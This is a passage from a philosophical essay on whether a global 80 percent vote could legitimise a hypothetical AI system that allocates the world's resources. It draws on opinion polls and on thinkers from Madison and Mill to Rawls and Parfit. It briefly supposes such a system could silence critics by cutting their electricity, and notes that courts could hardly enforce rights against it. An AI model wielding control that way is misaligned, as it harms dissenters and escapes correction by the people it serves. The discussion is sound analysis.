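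The panel consisted of volunteers, and the experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) report a larger experiment from the summer of 2022, with a sample of 1,205 Germans that matched the population by age, gender and education. Participants read about a process for choosing wind turbine sites in which either a citizens' council or an AI proposed the sites and a public authority made the final decision. People felt they had slightly less say when the AI made the proposals, but the researchers found no difference in how fair they considered the process or how willing they were to accept the decision. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security made no detectable difference either.

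People seem fairly comfortable with AI that advises officials, but more reluctant to let it decide. A system that manages resources makes the decisions itself, so it is harder to gain public acceptance for it than for an AI that recommends how much water each district should get and leaves the decision to a minister.

### American opinion in 2026

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies present as successes. Teslo (2026) published the results in November in *Building an unpopular world*. By her account, 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent take a negative view of a future run by AI, 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and only 20 percent welcome a world without work. These are her summaries of the questions, and answers can depend a good deal on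 the original wording.

If 59 percent reject a world run by superintelligent AI, at most 41 percent could be in favour, counting everyone who was unsure. To reach 80 percent, about two-thirds of the opponents would also have to change their minds. A shift of 21 points, the largest effect in the chatbot experiment by Velez and his colleagues, would raise support from 41 to 62 percent.

Polls with different questions give similar results. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trust AI to make ethical decisions. Five percent answered "a great deal" and 18 percent "a fair amount", while 64 percent said "not much" or "not at all". Thirty-two percent had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an October poll found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. The same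 share approves of the managing system in the test case, though some of the poll's respondents might consider a vote every ten years, as in Version A, enough control.

Using AI doesn't seem to make people want it in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, but that Americans are far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

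In an earlier survey, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked whether AI "more intelligent than humans" would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people". Seventeen percent expected benefit and 69 percent harm. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacks the survey for giving prominence to alarming answers and playing down the finding that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic. It also dismisses the question about AI more intelligent than humans as science fiction. But an AI system that manages global resources is hypothetical too, so a question about present-day chatbots would be a worse guide to how people would vote on it.

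Poll results call for caution because the choices offered affect the answers. In Blue Rose's November poll, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who wants a slowdown might press the button if the only alternative were to continue at full speed.

Younger Americans may also be more willing to let AI govern. Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. Thirty-five percent would let an AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce war casualties, while 56 percent were against it. Mentioning fewer casualties probably raised support. Still, a substantial minority supported a proposal more extreme than Version A, which suggests that opinion could change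 as these voters replace older ones.

### Whether other countries differ

Americans make up less than 5 percent of the world's adults, so a proposal could pass a world ballot without their support. Germans seem no keener than Americans. A survey cited by Lünich and colleagues found that only about 15 percent favoured using AI in political decisions. Opinion may be very different elsewhere. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI. Sixty percent of the Americans opposed the idea, but 66 percent of the Spaniards and 75 percent of the Chinese supported it. The national samples were small, and human members could still outvote an AI that held only a few seats in parliament.

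Suppose 70 percent of the roughly 900 million adults in Europe and North America voted against the managing system. They would account for more than half of the 1.2 billion no votes possible with 80 percent approval, so about 89 percent of adults everywhere else would have to vote yes.

Few surveys can show whether that is realistic. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, runs a survey series, Global Dialogues, that asks people in dozens of countries what they want from AI. Its respondents are closer to the electorate in the test case than those of any national poll. But it recruits them online, so it misses the roughly one quarter of humanity that does not use the internet. Many of those people are poor farmers, whose food and water would depend on the system's decisions as much as anyone's.

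## What a majority may not impose on dissenters

Most people who believe in majority rule also believe it has limits. A town may vote to build a road, but not to make one family build it without pay. If there are things a majority has no right to decide, a fair vote cannot give the AI system the right to do them, even with 80 percent approval.

### Majority tyranny

In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging Americans to ratify their Constitution, James Madison worried about factions. He meant groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the community's lasting good. Voting protects people from a small faction, because everyone else can outvote it, but it gives a majority faction what it wants. Madison thought the most common source of factions was the unequal distribution of property, which divides creditors from debtors and landowners from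 merchants.

Madison's remedy was a large republic. A larger population has more varied interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for violating the rights of others, and people who do share one will find it harder to act together. All the world's adults would form the largest and most varied electorate possible, so this argument seems to favour a world vote, but the world ballot lacks the elected representatives Madison also relied on to restrain public passions. The yes voters also don't need a common motive. The four groups that passed the package of four measures at the fifth group's expense had different motives, and they didn't have to organise because whoever wrote the package had done it for them.

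John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the term "self-government" hides the danger of a majority oppressing the rest. The people who exercise power are often not the people subject to it, so each person lives under government "of each by all the rest". Mill proposed that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. He also argued that if everyone in the world but one agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have to silence them.

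Mill's argument protects free speech against a majority of any size, whether 51 percent, 80 percent or everyone but one. It is harder to extend to water. Mill reasoned that silencing an opinion deprives everyone, including later generations, of a chance to correct their mistakes. He allowed that if an opinion were valuable only to its owner, it would matter whether the injury fell on a few people or on many. Water is valuable mainly to the people who use it, and a farmer who drains a river harms everyone downstream, so Mill's own rule lets society regulate her pump. His argument protects her freedom to criticise the managing system much better than it protects her use of water. Even that freedom would be fragile, because the system could silence its critics by cutting off their electricity and computing power.

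### The Tale of the Slave

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks you to imagine being a slave whose situation slowly improves. At first a brutal master beats you whenever he likes. Then he beats you only for breaking his rules, and later he shares things out among his slaves according to need and merit. He cuts your work to three days a week. Eventually he lets you take a job wherever you want, provided you send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can still change that share, call you back in an emergency and forbid risky pastimes such as mountain climbing.

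Next, the master hands these powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on how much of everyone's earnings to take and what to forbid. They let you join their discussions, and then promise to count your vote if their votes are tied, which never happens. Finally, they put your ballot in with theirs. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

He expects readers to have trouble finding one. An introduction to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) concludes that collective decision-making inevitably violates rights. On this reading, giving each person a say doesn't help, because only the majority's decision counts.

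One answer is that no single change has to be decisive. A heap of sand never seems to stop being a heap when one grain is removed, but it is no longer a heap when only a few grains are left. This is a fair reply to the form of the argument, but it doesn't explain what makes the end of the tale different from the beginning.

Democrats usually say the difference lies in how people stand towards one another. The original master could decide the slave's fate alone, and the slave had no such power over him. Once the slave's ballot is counted with the others, nobody can decide alone, and everybody lives under the same rules. His vote matters only if there is a tie, but the same is true of everyone else's. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) discusses Niko Kolodny's ideal of not being subordinate to others, which includes "having no other individual as master". The slave reaches that ideal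 only at the last step, because until then 10,000 people rank above him.

This is a good answer to the charge that voters are slaves, but Nozick still has a point about how much power the group holds. The last step gives you an equal share in controlling that power but doesn't reduce it. If the 10,000 could vote to have someone beaten before, they still can. The group also got its powers from a slave owner, who had no right to them. A dissenter could raise a similar objection to the world's voters controlling her valley's water.

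Version B is closer to the stage of the tale where a considerate master shares things out by need and merit than it is to the ending. People in Version B vote once on whether to have the system, and afterwards the system decides what each of them gets.

### Rights as limits, and who decides what they are

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes rights from collective goals. Producing more food is a collective goal, and pursuing it can justify giving one person less simply because others gain more. A right belongs to an individual and counts in favour of a decision even when respecting it sets back some goal and advances no other. Suppose that moving a farmer's water to better land would raise the total harvest from 100 tonnes to 110. The extra 10 tonnes are a good reason to move the water if she has no right to it, but if she has a right to enough water to live on,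 they don't justify leaving her with less than that.

Dworkin compared rights to trump cards. He thought a grave emergency could override a right, but ordinary gains to the public could not. According to Haworth (1979), he regarded free speech and religious freedom as rights that hold even if most people in a society would rather prohibit the speech or religious practice in question. A right that gave way whenever most people wanted something else would give dissenters no protection beyond their own votes.

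Waldron replies that people also disagree about rights. The farmer thinks she has a right to irrigate her land, while people in a hungry city think they have a right to the grain that her water could grow elsewhere. Each side may call the other's position tyrannical, as both sides do over abortion. Saying that rights limit majorities doesn't settle which rights there are, so somebody has to decide. Judges disagree about this too, and they also decide by majority vote, so five can overrule four. Waldron (2006) thinks a citizen who loses in court can reasonably ask why those nine people should settle the matter for everyone. If a majority of citizens decides wrongly, at least it has not excluded anyone from taking part as an equal.

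Waldron answers the objection that a majority should not judge its own case by arguing that whoever has the last word does this, including a court when it rules on the limits of majority power. Dworkin argues that a majority vote has no authority over someone whose fellow voters don't regard him with equal concern. Terrorists could not make their decision about a hostage's fate legitimate by giving him a vote. Waldron accepts a weaker version of this condition, in which people must take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are, but need not always get the answer right.

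Waldron also thinks that people talk too loosely about majority tyranny. In his view, someone who loses a vote suffers tyranny only if the decision is actually wrong and violates his own rights. Waldron worries about cases in which the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators outvote black ones to preserve white privilege. A pensioner in London who votes against the managing system because she distrusts computers has only lost a vote if her life then goes on as before. A herder who votes no because the system will close his wells may be a victim of tyranny when it closes them.

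In a footnote, Waldron says Dworkin persuaded him that some questions are unsuitable for a majority vote. If an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless somebody goes overboard, the passengers may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or choosing the oldest, but they should not vote on which person goes. By the same reasoning, the world's adults might vote on how to share water in a drought, but not on which district should go without. But everyone in the lifeboat may know who the oldest passenger is. Similarly, if forecasts can show which districts a general rule would leave without water, voting for the rule is not very different from voting against those districts.

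Waldron addresses who should decide disputes over rights, and he does not claim that majorities always decide them correctly. He accepts that a majority can act tyrannically, and someone it treats tyrannically has a moral complaint even if the majority was the right body to decide. So even Waldron's position conflicts with the claim that no moral objection remains after a fair 80 percent vote.

### Where a majority's authority ends

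*Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) defends a position between Dworkin's and Waldron's. Christiano agrees with Waldron that a majority's decisions bind dissenters, because an equal vote publicly treats everyone as an equal. But if a majority uses its votes to deny some people that equality, the reason for obeying it disappears. In his view, public equality requires democratic rights, basic freedoms such as speech and conscience, and an economic minimum.

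Christiano describes democratic authority in such cases as undercut rather than outweighed. Suppose a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. The harm to that person is fairly small, so if every democratic decision carried some weight, the legislature's decision might well outweigh it. Christiano thinks the decision carries no weight at all, just as a seriously immoral promise may carry none. The political theorist Corey Brettschneider disagrees. He holds that a decision keeps some democratic value even when it violates rights.

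Their disagreement affects whether 80 percent approval could justify overriding a dissenter's rights. If rights and democratic approval weigh against each other, a larger majority might outweigh those rights. If Christiano is correct, it cannot, because majority approval gives no weight to a decision that denies someone's equality.

Christiano keeps these limits narrow. A majority's decision can be seriously unjust and still bind people, provided it doesn't clearly treat anyone as an inferior. An allocation that gave a farmer less water than she deserved might bind her, but one that left her destitute would not. Waldron's problem partly remains, since people who agree that there should be an economic minimum will disagree about how high to set it. But they are unlikely to disagree that somebody without food is below it.

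Christiano also does not conclude that a council of experts should take over whenever a majority abuses its power. One would first have to show that the experts would violate people's equality less, and he thinks the evidence favours strong democracies over authoritarian states. He hopes for a global political community one day, but thinks it would be unwise for now to risk the limited justice of existing democracies for a speculative gain to the world.

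### Justification to every reasonable person

Another limit on majorities is that power must be justifiable to everyone who lives under it. Under Rawls's "liberal principle of legitimacy," political power is legitimate only if it is exercised in accordance with a constitution whose essential parts every reasonable and rational citizen could endorse. Citizens need not have agreed to it. Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, offer one another fair terms of cooperation and are willing to justify them on grounds the others could accept.

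David Estlund proposes a related test, the qualified acceptability requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a decision procedure must do better than chance, and it must be defensible as the best available, or nearly so, in terms acceptable to "all qualified points of view". Under this test, making better decisions would not be enough to justify rule by a very capable AI.

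For both Rawls and Estlund, a single qualified objection can defeat the case for a power, but unqualified objections cannot, however many people raise them. Someone who voted against the AI system because it would give all races the same rations does not have a qualified objection, but someone who voted against it because they think people should control their own food supply seems to have one. It is harder to know how to treat the objection of someone who believes that the local river is sacred and that nobody may divert it.

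Whether the system can be justified to dissenters therefore depends on who counts as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma in setting that standard. A standard demanding enough to produce agreement will exclude many thoughtful people, and the theory then no longer shows much respect for their opinions, but people won't agree if the standard is loose enough to include nearly everyone. If 1 percent of the dissenters had a valid objection to the managing system, nobody could justify it to those 12 million people.

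Rawls tried to reduce the agreement needed by basing institutions only on principles that people share. But leaving out disputed principles is not neutral either. Suppose everyone agrees that the system should give some weight to need, but only some people think it should also reward hard work. If it ignores hard work, those people will consider it unjust, as their opponents would if it rewarded hard work. Estlund faces a further problem, because a cult could declare that only its own members are qualified. He accepts that one must simply be right about who is qualified, which leaves dissenters arguing about the question the test was supposed to settle.

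The requirement is more useful for comparing the two versions than for reaching a final judgment on either. A person who distrusts the system might reasonably accept Version A because its powers are limited and a majority can end it. Version B would be much harder to justify to her without assuming the trust she lacks.

### People who always lose

A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote because the same people always vote against it. Suppose a community makes 100 decisions, each by 80 percent to 20. If the same fifth of the people lose each time, they never get what they voted for. If the losing fifth changes at random, each person loses about 20 times, and hardly anyone loses more than 30. In both cases, the average person gets what she voted for 80 percent of the time, so the average can't be used to tell whether there is a persistent minority.

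Northern Ireland had its own parliament from 1921 to 1972. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, won a majority at every election. Nationalists, who were mostly Catholic and made up about a third of the population, never entered government. Historians usually credit them with only one law, the Wild Birds Protection Act of 1931.

Christiano thinks that a persistent minority undercuts a majority's authority even if everyone has an equal vote, because its members in effect cannot influence the law. He recommends giving such a group some autonomy or strong rights to be consulted. Some groups may always lose because their proposals are bad. If a group wants to abolish vaccination, that is a reason to let the majority win on vaccination, but it doesn't justify ignoring the group on housing, schools and everything else.

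A person can also suffer badly from a single vote if she has much more at stake than the people who outvote her. Suppose 80 people would each gain 1 from moving a river and 20 would each lose 10. The proposal wins, although it does 200 units of harm for 80 of benefit. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that a majority with a weak preference overruling a minority with a strong one was the nearest modern equivalent of the tyranny Madison feared, but he doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem.

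Economists have since proposed voting rules that take into account how strongly voters feel. Under storable votes, devised by Alessandra Casella, people receive one vote for each decision and can save it for a later one. In a community of 100, a bloc of 20 could skip four decisions and then cast 100 votes on the fifth. If the other 80 people cast one vote each time, the bloc would win one decision in five instead of none. But voters can run out of votes just before a vital decision, and whoever controls the agenda can make this happen.

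Under quadratic voting, which Glen Weyl has championed, people buy votes, and each extra vote costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten cost 100. This gives people a reason to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In the river example, the 80 supporters might buy one vote each and the 20 opponents ten each, so the opponents would win by 200 votes to 80. But if the credits are money, the result also depends on wealth. Someone with a million dollars can buy 1,000 votes, while a farmer with 100 dollars can buy only ten, even if her whole livelihood is at stake. When Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills in 2019, they avoided this problem by giving each member 100 tokens. With equal tokens, the votes show which issues matter most to each voter, but not whether one voter cares more than another.

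Either rule would help a minority win some of the decisions it cares about most. But a determined majority can save or buy votes too, so the minority could still lose something it cannot live without.

### Food, water and land

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that everyone has a right to subsistence, which includes clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and basic preventive health care. He called this right basic because people need it to enjoy any other right. Someone who controls your food can threaten to withhold it unless you give up your freedom of speech or your vote. In Shue's view, others must avoid depriving people of subsistence, protect them from being deprived of it, and help those who have lost it.

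His argument is especially strong for a system that allocates food and water. If the system can let people go hungry, their right to vote against it in ten years does little to protect them. A subsistence floor is a minimum that no allocation may push anyone below, whatever the voters want.

The floor for water need not take much of the supply. A person can meet basic household needs with about 50 litres a day, or 18 cubic metres a year. A hectare of irrigated wheat can use 5,000 cubic metres, enough to meet those needs for more than 270 people for a year. Food is harder to guarantee, because a global harvest failure could leave too little to feed everybody. The floor would then be impossible to maintain, and people would be in the same position as those in Waldron's lifeboat. But as long as there is enough food, a majority vote does not justify letting anyone go hungry.

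Guaranteeing each person a minimum does not protect a way of life. If the system took a farmer's land and sent her adequate rations, it would respect her right to food but leave her permanently dependent on the system. International law gives peoples some further protection. Article 1(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, says that "in no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." It makes no exception for majority votes. But the covenant doesn't define a people, and the 1.2 billion dissenters are probably not one, since they may have nothing in common except how they voted.

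In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 1803, which declares that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources and must exercise it for national development and the well-being of their people. Many members had recently been colonies and wanted control of mines and oilfields run by foreign companies. The resolution was not binding, but in 2005 the International Court of Justice recognised the principle as part of customary law. Under this principle, a country could place its own rivers under the AI system, but voters elsewhere could not make that decision for it.

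In the 1970s, the political theorist Charles Beitz argued that nobody deserves to have been born above an oilfield, so people in resource-poor countries may be entitled to a share of what resource-rich countries have. This is a strong argument for redistributing oil income but a weaker one for taking a herding community's only wells, because the community's claim to survive doesn't depend on having deserved the water.

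Indigenous peoples have a more specific protection, called free, prior and informed consent. The community must be able to decide without pressure, with the relevant information, and before a project begins. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments may not relocate Indigenous peoples without this consent. Governments must also consult them in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands or water. Lawyers disagree about whether the consultation rule amounts to a veto.

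Ángela Poma Poma was an Aymara alpaca farmer in the Peruvian Andes, where the government drew off groundwater to supply the coastal city of Tacna. The wetlands where her animals grazed dried up, and many of the animals died. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, found that Peru had violated her right to enjoy her community's culture. It said that consultation would not have been enough, because a measure that so seriously damaged the community's economic life required the community's free, prior and informed consent. If Peru had held a referendum first, the people of Tacna could easily have outvoted the herders, and the committee's reasoning would still have applied.

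Roughly 476 million people, about 6 percent of humanity, are Indigenous, so the managing system could win 80 percent of the world's vote without the support of any of them. International law requires an Indigenous community's consent, but some members may disagree with their leaders, and that requirement does not protect them from their own majority.

### Whose complaints a vote cannot answer

A dissenter in Version A has no complaint of the kind discussed here if she keeps her freedoms, has enough to live on and is sometimes on the winning side. She may still object that she never consented or that the world was the wrong electorate. But if she objects only that the system allocates some resources less well than she would like, Christiano and Waldron would both tell her to campaign for its repeal.

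Anyone the system pushes below the subsistence floor, or punishes for criticising it, has a complaint in either version, regardless of how they voted. A person who voted yes because she believed the system would feed her has as strong a claim to food as her neighbour who voted no.

Version A might be acceptable to Indigenous communities and other peoples who depend on a particular river or stretch of land if its limited scope or its opt-outs left those resources under their control. Version B takes those resources without asking each people separately, so peoples that refused have a complaint even if they receive more food than before. A persistent minority could also form under Version A if the same herders lost every ten-yearly vote. They would then need some autonomy, not just a chance to win the next vote. Under Version B, such a group could lose everything in a single vote, because that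 vote determines every later allocation and the group would need 80 percent support to reverse it.

In Version B, even dissenters whom the system treats well have reason to object. Republican philosophers such as Pettit hold that a person is unfree if she lives under a power that can interfere with her at will, even if it never does. The designers could answer part of this objection by writing a subsistence floor and other rights into the system's rules. But someone would still have to enforce those rights against the system, and a court that ordered it to restore a district's water would depend on it for electricity.

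## People not yet born

The dissenters at least got to vote. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which tabulates United Nations projections, puts births at about 363,000 a day, and every one of those babies would grow up under a managing system that nobody had asked them about. On the same projections about 9.3 billion people will be born between 2027 and 2100, far more than the 5.9 billion adults who took part in the world ballot. One can turn this into an argument against the system:

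1. The managing system will rule people who are not yet born when the vote takes place.
2. Those people have no vote on whether to create it.
3. Nobody may rule people who had no vote on creating the power that rules them.
4. So the managing system may not rule people born after the vote.

The first two premises are true of both versions. The size of the majority makes no difference, since even unanimous approval by the living would leave out everyone born later. But if the third premise were true, almost every lasting law in the world would be illegitimate. Nobody alive today voted for the United States Constitution, or for the politicians who passed Germany's Civil Code in 1896. Even a speed limit set last month applies to a driver who turned 18 today. Someone who accepts this result is close to philosophical anarchism and has no objection specific to the managing system.

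### What separates Version B from an old law

A critic needs a weaker premise that rules out Version B but not the Civil Code. The natural choice is to require a vote on keeping a power instead of a vote on creating it. A German born in 2000 had no part in writing the Code, but parliament can amend it by an ordinary majority, and her vote for parliament counts as much as anyone's. Version A would give her a similar say every ten years. Under Version B, she would have to wait for somebody to call a repeal vote, and a simple majority would not be enough to win it.

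This can't be the whole difference, because people accept some laws that are even harder to undo. Germany's postwar constitution, the Basic Law, forbids any amendment that touches human dignity or the principle of democracy, so not even a unanimous parliament may abolish them. Few people call this tyranny by the dead. The ban takes a small set of decisions away from later Germans, mainly so that nobody can take away the rest. Version B takes away decisions about food, water, energy, land and computing power, which affect nearly everything else. People can still earn a living under a bad inheritance law, but they have little to fall back on if food and water are badly allocated.

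Irreversibility alone isn't an objection either. Doctors meant the eradication of smallpox to be permanent, and nobody born since has reason to complain. Permanence makes mistakes more harmful, so it matters most where people are likely to make them.

Using up resources is a different problem, because no later vote can reverse it. If farmers emptied the Ogallala Aquifer, which lies beneath the American Great Plains, rain would take about 6,000 years to refill it, by a common estimate. If a managing system drained it in nine years, the aquifer would be empty by the time of Version A's first scheduled ballot. Version A therefore addresses the complaint about votes much better than it addresses the loss of resources.

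### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and said that nobody seemed to have raised the question before. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it outright. The principle was less novel than the question, since the idea that the earth is a common stock for people to live on was a cliché by Jefferson's day, according to *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan, 1993).

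Jefferson argued that a landowner has no natural right to bind his land after his death. If he did, he could spend the produce of several generations in advance, and the land would then belong to the dead. A society has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't bind its successors either. In the simplest case, a whole generation turns 21 on the same day and dies together 34 years later. Its members may take on a debt lasting 34 years when they are 21, but only one year when they are 54.

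Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked for the point at which most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. He used a table by the naturalist Buffon of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society where that many people were born every year and lived to those ages. It would have 348,417 members over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he thought, a debt, a law or a constitution expires, and anyone who goes on enforcing it acts by force and not by right.

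Jefferson also considered the reply that later people can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that the power to repeal would be as good as expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. Version B adds another impediment by writing the 80 percent rule into the system.

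The 19-year limit does not give everyone a say, though. Someone who comes of age a year after a law passes must obey it for 18 years without having voted on it. By the end of the term, people who came of age after the vote make up about half of the adults in Jefferson's imaginary society. If they can be bound for that long, a law isn't illegitimate merely because some of the people it binds never voted on it.

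### Madison's reply

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws that contain binding commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws, and he found a different difficulty in each.

Madison objected that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age. The revisions would breed factions, and if people failed to agree on a replacement in time, there would be no government at all. On debts, he argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead cleared fields and built harbours, and people who benefit from these improvements owe something in return. A debt may also benefit people born later, as when a country borrows to repel an invader whose rule would have lasted for generations. Madison thought the debt the United States then owed was perhaps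 mainly for the benefit of posterity. His test was that the living should not inherit more in debts than in benefits.

Letting ordinary laws expire would threaten property. As the expiry date approached, land would lose value because nobody could be sure who would own it afterwards, and people who wanted to restore the old titles would fight people who wanted new ones. A system that manages resources would have the same problem if its allocations expired. Few farmers would plant olive trees, which take years to bear well, if their right to water might lapse before the first good harvest.

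Madison thought only tacit assent could bind people to laws made before they were born, and that one could infer it when they did not expressly dissent. He argued that majority rule would collapse without tacit assent, because a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement to which every member must have assented. If assent could never be tacit, each person who came of age would have to accept that agreement expressly before any majority could bind her.

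This is a better argument for tacit assent than the one about using a country's roads, because it explains what people would lose by rejecting tacit assent. But it shows only that tacit assent would be convenient, not that anyone has given it. Madison's condition that no positive dissent appears also counts against Version B, because the system would continue even if 70 percent of adults voted to end it.

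Madison did not reject Jefferson's idea altogether. He said he would be pleased to see the United States proclaim it as a curb on unjust or unnecessary burdens, though he had little hope that this would happen.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, defended Madison's side in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), arguing that constitutional limits also create powers. Rules of grammar restrict how people may arrange words, but without them people could say very little to one another. Similarly, a crowd of citizens can't decide anything until some rule establishes who votes, when, and how to count the votes. People who inherit such rules can argue about taxes without first agreeing on a way of arguing. Some limits also protect later majorities from earlier ones, since a majority that abolished elections today would leave future majorities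 unable to vote.

Holmes's argument supports Version A's rule that a vote must take place every ten years, even if most people in a given decade would rather not bother. Version B's repeal rule seems to enable little besides long-term planning, and mostly makes one possible decision very difficult.

Another defence compares a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster made the comparison famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but had largely abandoned it for constitutions by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He had come to think that constitution-makers usually want to bind other people, such as their rivals and successors. He also pointed out that a society has nobody outside it to enforce the restraints it places on itself.

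A managing system could make the commitment binding, because it would enforce its rules even when most people begged it to stop. That makes Elster's first doubt more serious. Ulysses had himself tied up, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. The yes voters in Version B would be binding their grandchildren, with no agreed time for the restraint to end.

### Jefferson's sum today

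Adults live much longer now than in Buffon's table. According to UN projections, half of the adults of 2026 will have died by roughly 2065, so Jefferson's 19 years become about 39. But the number of adults is also growing, and only 80 percent of adults voted yes, so the yes voters will stop being a majority of living adults well before half of them have died.

Let *s* be the share of living adults who were already adults at the time of the vote. If yes and no voters die at the same rate, surviving yes voters make up 0.8*s* of all living adults. They stop being a majority on the date when the electorate of 2026 falls to 62.5 percent of living adults, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

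Statistics Times gives the number of deaths projected for each year, and Visic gives the ages of people alive in 2026. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* puts the world's population at 9.66 billion in 2050, and *how many children under 5 worldwide* projects that about 2.36 billion of those people will be under 18. The following estimates combine these figures.

| Year | Living adults (billions) | Adults of 2026 still alive (billions) | Surviving yes voters as a share of living adults |
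|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 80% |
| 2036 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 64% |
| 2047 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 2055 | 7.5 | 3.8 | about 40% |
| 2065 | 7.8 | 3.0 | about 30% |

The crossover comes in about 2047, 21 years after the vote. The estimate assumes a ballot in mid-2026 with a voting age of 18 and uses the UN's central projection. It also subtracts about 150 million deaths among people who were not yet adults in 2026. If young adults supported the system more than older adults did, yes voters would die more slowly than no voters and the crossover would come later.

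Future birth rates will have little effect on the world's population growth up to 2054. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) attributes 79 percent of that growth to the youth of today's population. Of the 7.2 billion adults in 2047, about 2.3 billion will have been children at the time of the vote and only 0.4 billion will not yet have been born. So the first people to inherit the system without having voted on it would mostly be today's children. Organisers could give some of them a say by lowering the voting age, but they could not do anything similar for people not yet born.

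Those who grew up with the system may like it, so the crossover doesn't mean that most people will oppose it in 2047. Under Version A, people would vote on it again in 2036 and 2046, but Version B never requires another vote. Even if someone called a repeal vote, the surviving yes voters could block repeal without help from anyone younger until some time in the 2070s, when the youngest of them would be in their sixties.

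### The non-identity problem

People born two hundred years from now can't yet object to anything. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit showed that it is much less obvious than it seems that we could harm them by leaving them exhausted soil.

Suppose the managing system keeps food cheap for a century by wearing out the world's farmland. Cheap food changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child, and that child's descendants will be different people too. After about two centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the system had looked after the soil. Their lives are poorer than those of the people who would have existed instead, but still worth living. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, wearing out the soil has harmed none of them.

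Parfit thought the policy was worse than conservation, even though it was worse for nobody in particular. He held that when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. Comparing outcomes is harder when a policy also changes how many people live, as a food policy surely would. In that book, Parfit looked for a principle that covered those cases but did not find one that satisfied him.

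Other philosophers argue that the policy wrongs particular people. James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still violated his rights. Similarly, people may have a right to fertile soil even if they owe their existence to the policy that ruined it. One objection is that nobody could have respected that right in their case, since they would not have existed if the soil had been better. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman instead question the definition of harm. In their view, putting someone in a bad state such as pain or hunger can harm her even if she had no better alternative. This view fits the case well, but it also seems to imply that all parents harm their children, because every life includes some pain. David Boonin found none of the proposed solutions convincing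 and argued in 2014 that we should accept the surprising conclusion.

Gregory Kavka gives the most useful example for legitimacy. A couple who had not planned to have a child accept $50,000 from a rich man to conceive one who will be his slave. The child would not otherwise have existed, and his life may be worth living, but he still has good reason to deny that the man may own him. A woman born under Version B in 2226 could likewise deny the system's right to rule her without claiming that she would have been better off if the world had voted no. The non-identity problem therefore weakens complaints about how little the system leaves to distant generations much more than it weakens complaints about who decides. It does not apply to the 2.4 billion children alive at the time of the vote, because they exist whatever the result.

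### How much to leave behind

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed the just savings principle as a standard for what one generation owes the next. Under this principle, each generation should preserve what it has gained in culture and knowledge, keep just institutions in working order, and put aside enough capital for its successors to do the same. The duty to save is greatest while a society is still building just institutions. Once they are secure, people need only maintain them, so Rawls did not require generations to keep making their successors richer.

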